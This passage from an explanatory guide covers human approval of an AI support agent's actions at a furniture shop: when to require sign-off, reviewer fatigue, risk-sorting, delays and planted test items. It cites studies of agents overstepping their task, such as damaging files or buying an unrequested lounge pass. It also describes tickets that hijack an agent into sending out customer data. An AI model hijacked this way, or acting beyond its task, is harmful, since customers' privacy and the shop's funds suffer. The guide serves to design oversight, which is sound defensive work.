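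Complaints and appeals are also submissions from interested parties. A competitor can report an honest advertisement as a scam, and an appeal is an argument for changing the verdict, much like the false comments in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The model that made the first decision shouldn't decide the appeal. A complaint can move a submission up an employee's queue, but a hundred complaints from new accounts shouldn't automatically remove the submission.

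A shop of this size can have an employee decide every appeal. If the agent rejects 1,000 reviews a month and 5% of their authors appeal, the 50 appeals take about four hours at five minutes each. A large platform may have too many appeals for employees to decide them all. It could have a separate model judge the original post without the appeal, restore the post if that model finds nothing wrong, and send the remaining appeals to people.

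## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Many of the furniture shop's safeguards pass work to an employee, such as a refund that doesn't fit the form or an appeal against a rejected review. Approval is less work for the employee because the agent prepares an action, the shop's software holds it, and the employee only has to accept or refuse it. Under Meta's Rule of Two, such approval can justify an agent that reads strangers' text, sees private data and makes changes.

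Requiring approval adds an independent check before an action can do harm, whereas an audit a week later can only detect the harm. An employee may not be fooled by a ticket that has hijacked the agent, and can then stop the agent from sending a customer's address outside the company.

The check is independent only if the employee sees what the customer wrote, not just the agent's account of it. The employee also has to understand what the action will do, have time to consider it and be free to refuse. The law firm DLA Piper lists similar conditions from a checklist by the EU's data protection supervisor: authority, competence, independence, time and information. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) adds a condition from an earlier report by the supervisor, that people must be able to act without fear of repercussions. A support desk that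 ranks employees by tickets closed per hour would fail that condition, because every refusal makes more work.

### How people answer permission requests

The best recent data come from software development. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

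Approving 97% of requests would be sensible if 97% of them were safe. To find out whether people notice a bad one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

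Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had a reason to welcome this result. The testers also had less reason to care than developers working on their own code. Still, a support employee who approves refunds from company funds all day is in a rather similar position to the testers, and the gap between the testers and the classifier is very wide. In the published counts, testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone.

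In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. That would be a serious problem at a support desk, where the person giving the instructions may be the attacker.

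Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people judge rare, important decisions better than routine ones. Anthropic has some evidence that they do, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. But a developer may reject a plan simply because another approach seems better, so the figure shows that people read plans but doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

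Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

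### Why attention fades

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has performed well before. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings. Researchers knew about both long before AI agents. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which people clicked past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Some of those sites were probably safe, but a warning that people usually dismiss gives them little protection.

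*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects agents with what the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more work a system takes over, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less able that person is to step in when something goes wrong. An employee who no longer handles ordinary refunds may not recognise an unusual one.

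By the same logic, a better model can make approval less effective. An employee has a reason to keep looking for errors when one proposal in ten is wrong, but may go weeks without seeing one when the rate is one in 2,000. A company therefore can't estimate how often bad actions will get through simply by multiplying the model's failure rate by the employee's, because the employee's rate may rise as the model's falls.

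Reviewers can also reject actions they should approve. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that reviewers sometimes reject a system's suggestions on principle, and that human intervention can make results worse. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. After one mistaken refund, an employee at the shop might refuse later requests that are genuine.

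### Sorting 2,000 actions a day

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, or about six for each ticket. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take employees 16.7 hours a day (2,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600), which is more than two people can do in a full working day. Most of the actions are harmless, such as looking up the customer's order or checking where a parcel is.

If the shop requires approval only for the 3% of actions that move money, change credentials or send records out, 60 actions remain and reviewing them takes 30 minutes. They might be 50 refunds, seven changes of email address and three requests for copies of records. The refund software described earlier could settle about 40 of the refunds with its own checks, leaving 20 actions for a person, who could spend 90 seconds on each in the same half hour.

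Official guidance supports sorting actions by type. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. It recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval for steps such as resetting a system or deleting important records. It also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist (EDPS, 2026) accepts lighter oversight where the risk to people is lower.

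The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists permanent deletion, payments and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions that might need approval. A support desk that took the last example literally would need a person to approve every reply. If the desk already limits the agent's replies to the customer on the ticket, it can require approval only for anything else that leaves the company. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a company should explicitly assign some form of oversight to each of transfers, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages, but that they don't all need the same form.

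Sorting by type doesn't guarantee good answers to the requests that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The results depended on how people gave permission:

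| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model passes some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action | 10.9 | 40% |

People who set rules received fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, but they also blocked fewer unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Nothing real was at stake, and a session of 18 actions is too short to show the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50. The gap between the rule-setters and the people helped by a model could also be due to chance.

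The study still shows a weakness in "ask", which only postpones a decision. For unrequested looks at private data, 23 of the 35 rule-setters chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked all of them without stopping any necessary action. The shop should enforce its firm refusals in code. No employee should be asked to approve sending one customer's records to another, or be able to waive the identity check before an email address changes.

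### What the approver sees

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. Short requests save the reviewer's attention, but a hijacked agent may have written them, so the reviewer also needs to see the original material. The shop can have its ordinary software build the request from the action itself, listing the amount, the recipient, the account and what will change. The customer's message should appear beside the request as plain text, and the agent's explanation should come last, labelled as the agent's.

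People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, a tendency called anchoring. For the few most serious actions, the employee could therefore read the ticket and choose a response before the screen shows what the agent proposed. If this adds a minute to each of the shop's ten larger daily refunds, it takes ten minutes a day. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests having the person write a reason before approving or rejecting. Either step would be a nuisance for small refunds, such as those of $5.

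The approval screen should also let employees refuse in more than one way. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and rejecting the agent's whole approach. An employee who finds a refund too large may want the agent to propose a smaller one. If the ticket looks like an attack, the agent shouldn't get another try, and the employee should be able to take over the ticket with one click.

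Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue or haste. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a model whose high-confidence predictions of people's permission choices were 94.4% accurate. Such a model could greatly reduce the number of approval prompts, but it also learns from any choices people made without reading.

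### Delay, notice and later review

Approval in advance isn't the only way to involve a person. For the shop's 2,000 daily actions, the choices compare like this:

| Choice | Where it fits | What it misses | Employees' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | A short trial with few tickets | More and more as attention fades | 16.7 hours |
| Approval by type of action | Money, credentials and records leaving the company | Harm from a type that nobody listed | 30 minutes |
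| Delay with a right to undo | Refunds and delivery changes | Anything nobody looks at before the delay ends | Depends on how many get a look |
| Notice to the account holder through an existing contact | Changes to an account | Owners who don't read it in time | Only the objections |
| Review after the fact | Frequent actions that are easy to reverse | Harm that is already done | 50 minutes for 100 actions |

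For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which a person can cancel, and a chance to undo the action afterwards. The shop could hold refunds for two hours before paying them, which few customers would notice. Someone has to check them during those two hours, or the delay achieves nothing. The shop could make this easier by listing the held refunds together, where five claims from one new account would stand out more than if they were seen separately over the morning.

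A notice to the customer, like the one suggested earlier for a new email address, reaches the one person who knows for certain whether the request was genuine. It does not help when the agent's action harms the shop instead of the customer.

Sending customer records outside the company needs prior approval or a block, because neither delay nor later review can undo the disclosure once a stranger has read a customer's address. Reversible actions can have less oversight. For example, Anthropic's automated check lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without review because developers can inspect and reverse those edits later.

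### When approval has become a formality

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If reviewers accept nearly every action, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of proposals if only one in 1,000 were wrong.

Response times are easier to interpret. Most people need about 25 seconds to read a 100-word ticket, so an employee who approves one after three seconds hasn't read it. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Asking employees whether they feel in control is less useful, since participants in Yan's experiment reported feeling highly in control under all three methods, including the one that blocked least.

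Test items with a known answer give the most direct evidence of whether approvers catch bad requests. The shop could add five a month to each approver's queue, such as a refund on a ticket that asks only for assembly instructions. The software must mark each one internally so that approving it has no effect. Five is enough to detect a severe problem. Someone who caught bad requests at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers would have about one chance in 650 of catching four or more of the five. Employees should know that test items exist, but not which requests they are.

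If approvers miss several, the shop should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. Until it fixes the problem, it can lower the limits on that type of action or have employees handle those tickets from the start. It should also recheck approvals made since the last good result, beginning with the largest payments and any records that left the company.

Telling people to concentrate harder probably won't be enough, since 86% of paid testers failed in the same way. The shop should look for approval requests it can remove because software could decide them or the action is easy to undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and maintaining their skill in the underlying work. An approver might spend the morning answering tickets without the agent, then take over the approval queue for an hour after lunch.

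The shop also has to decide what happens when the approver can't be reached. IMDA advises denying the action by default. If the 60 requests arrive evenly around the clock and employees work eight hours a day, 40 requests will wait, some until the next morning. Most customers can wait that long for a refund. For an urgent case, such as an owner trying to stop a thief from using an account, the shop could let the agent freeze the account immediately and let an employee decide whether to unfreeze it.
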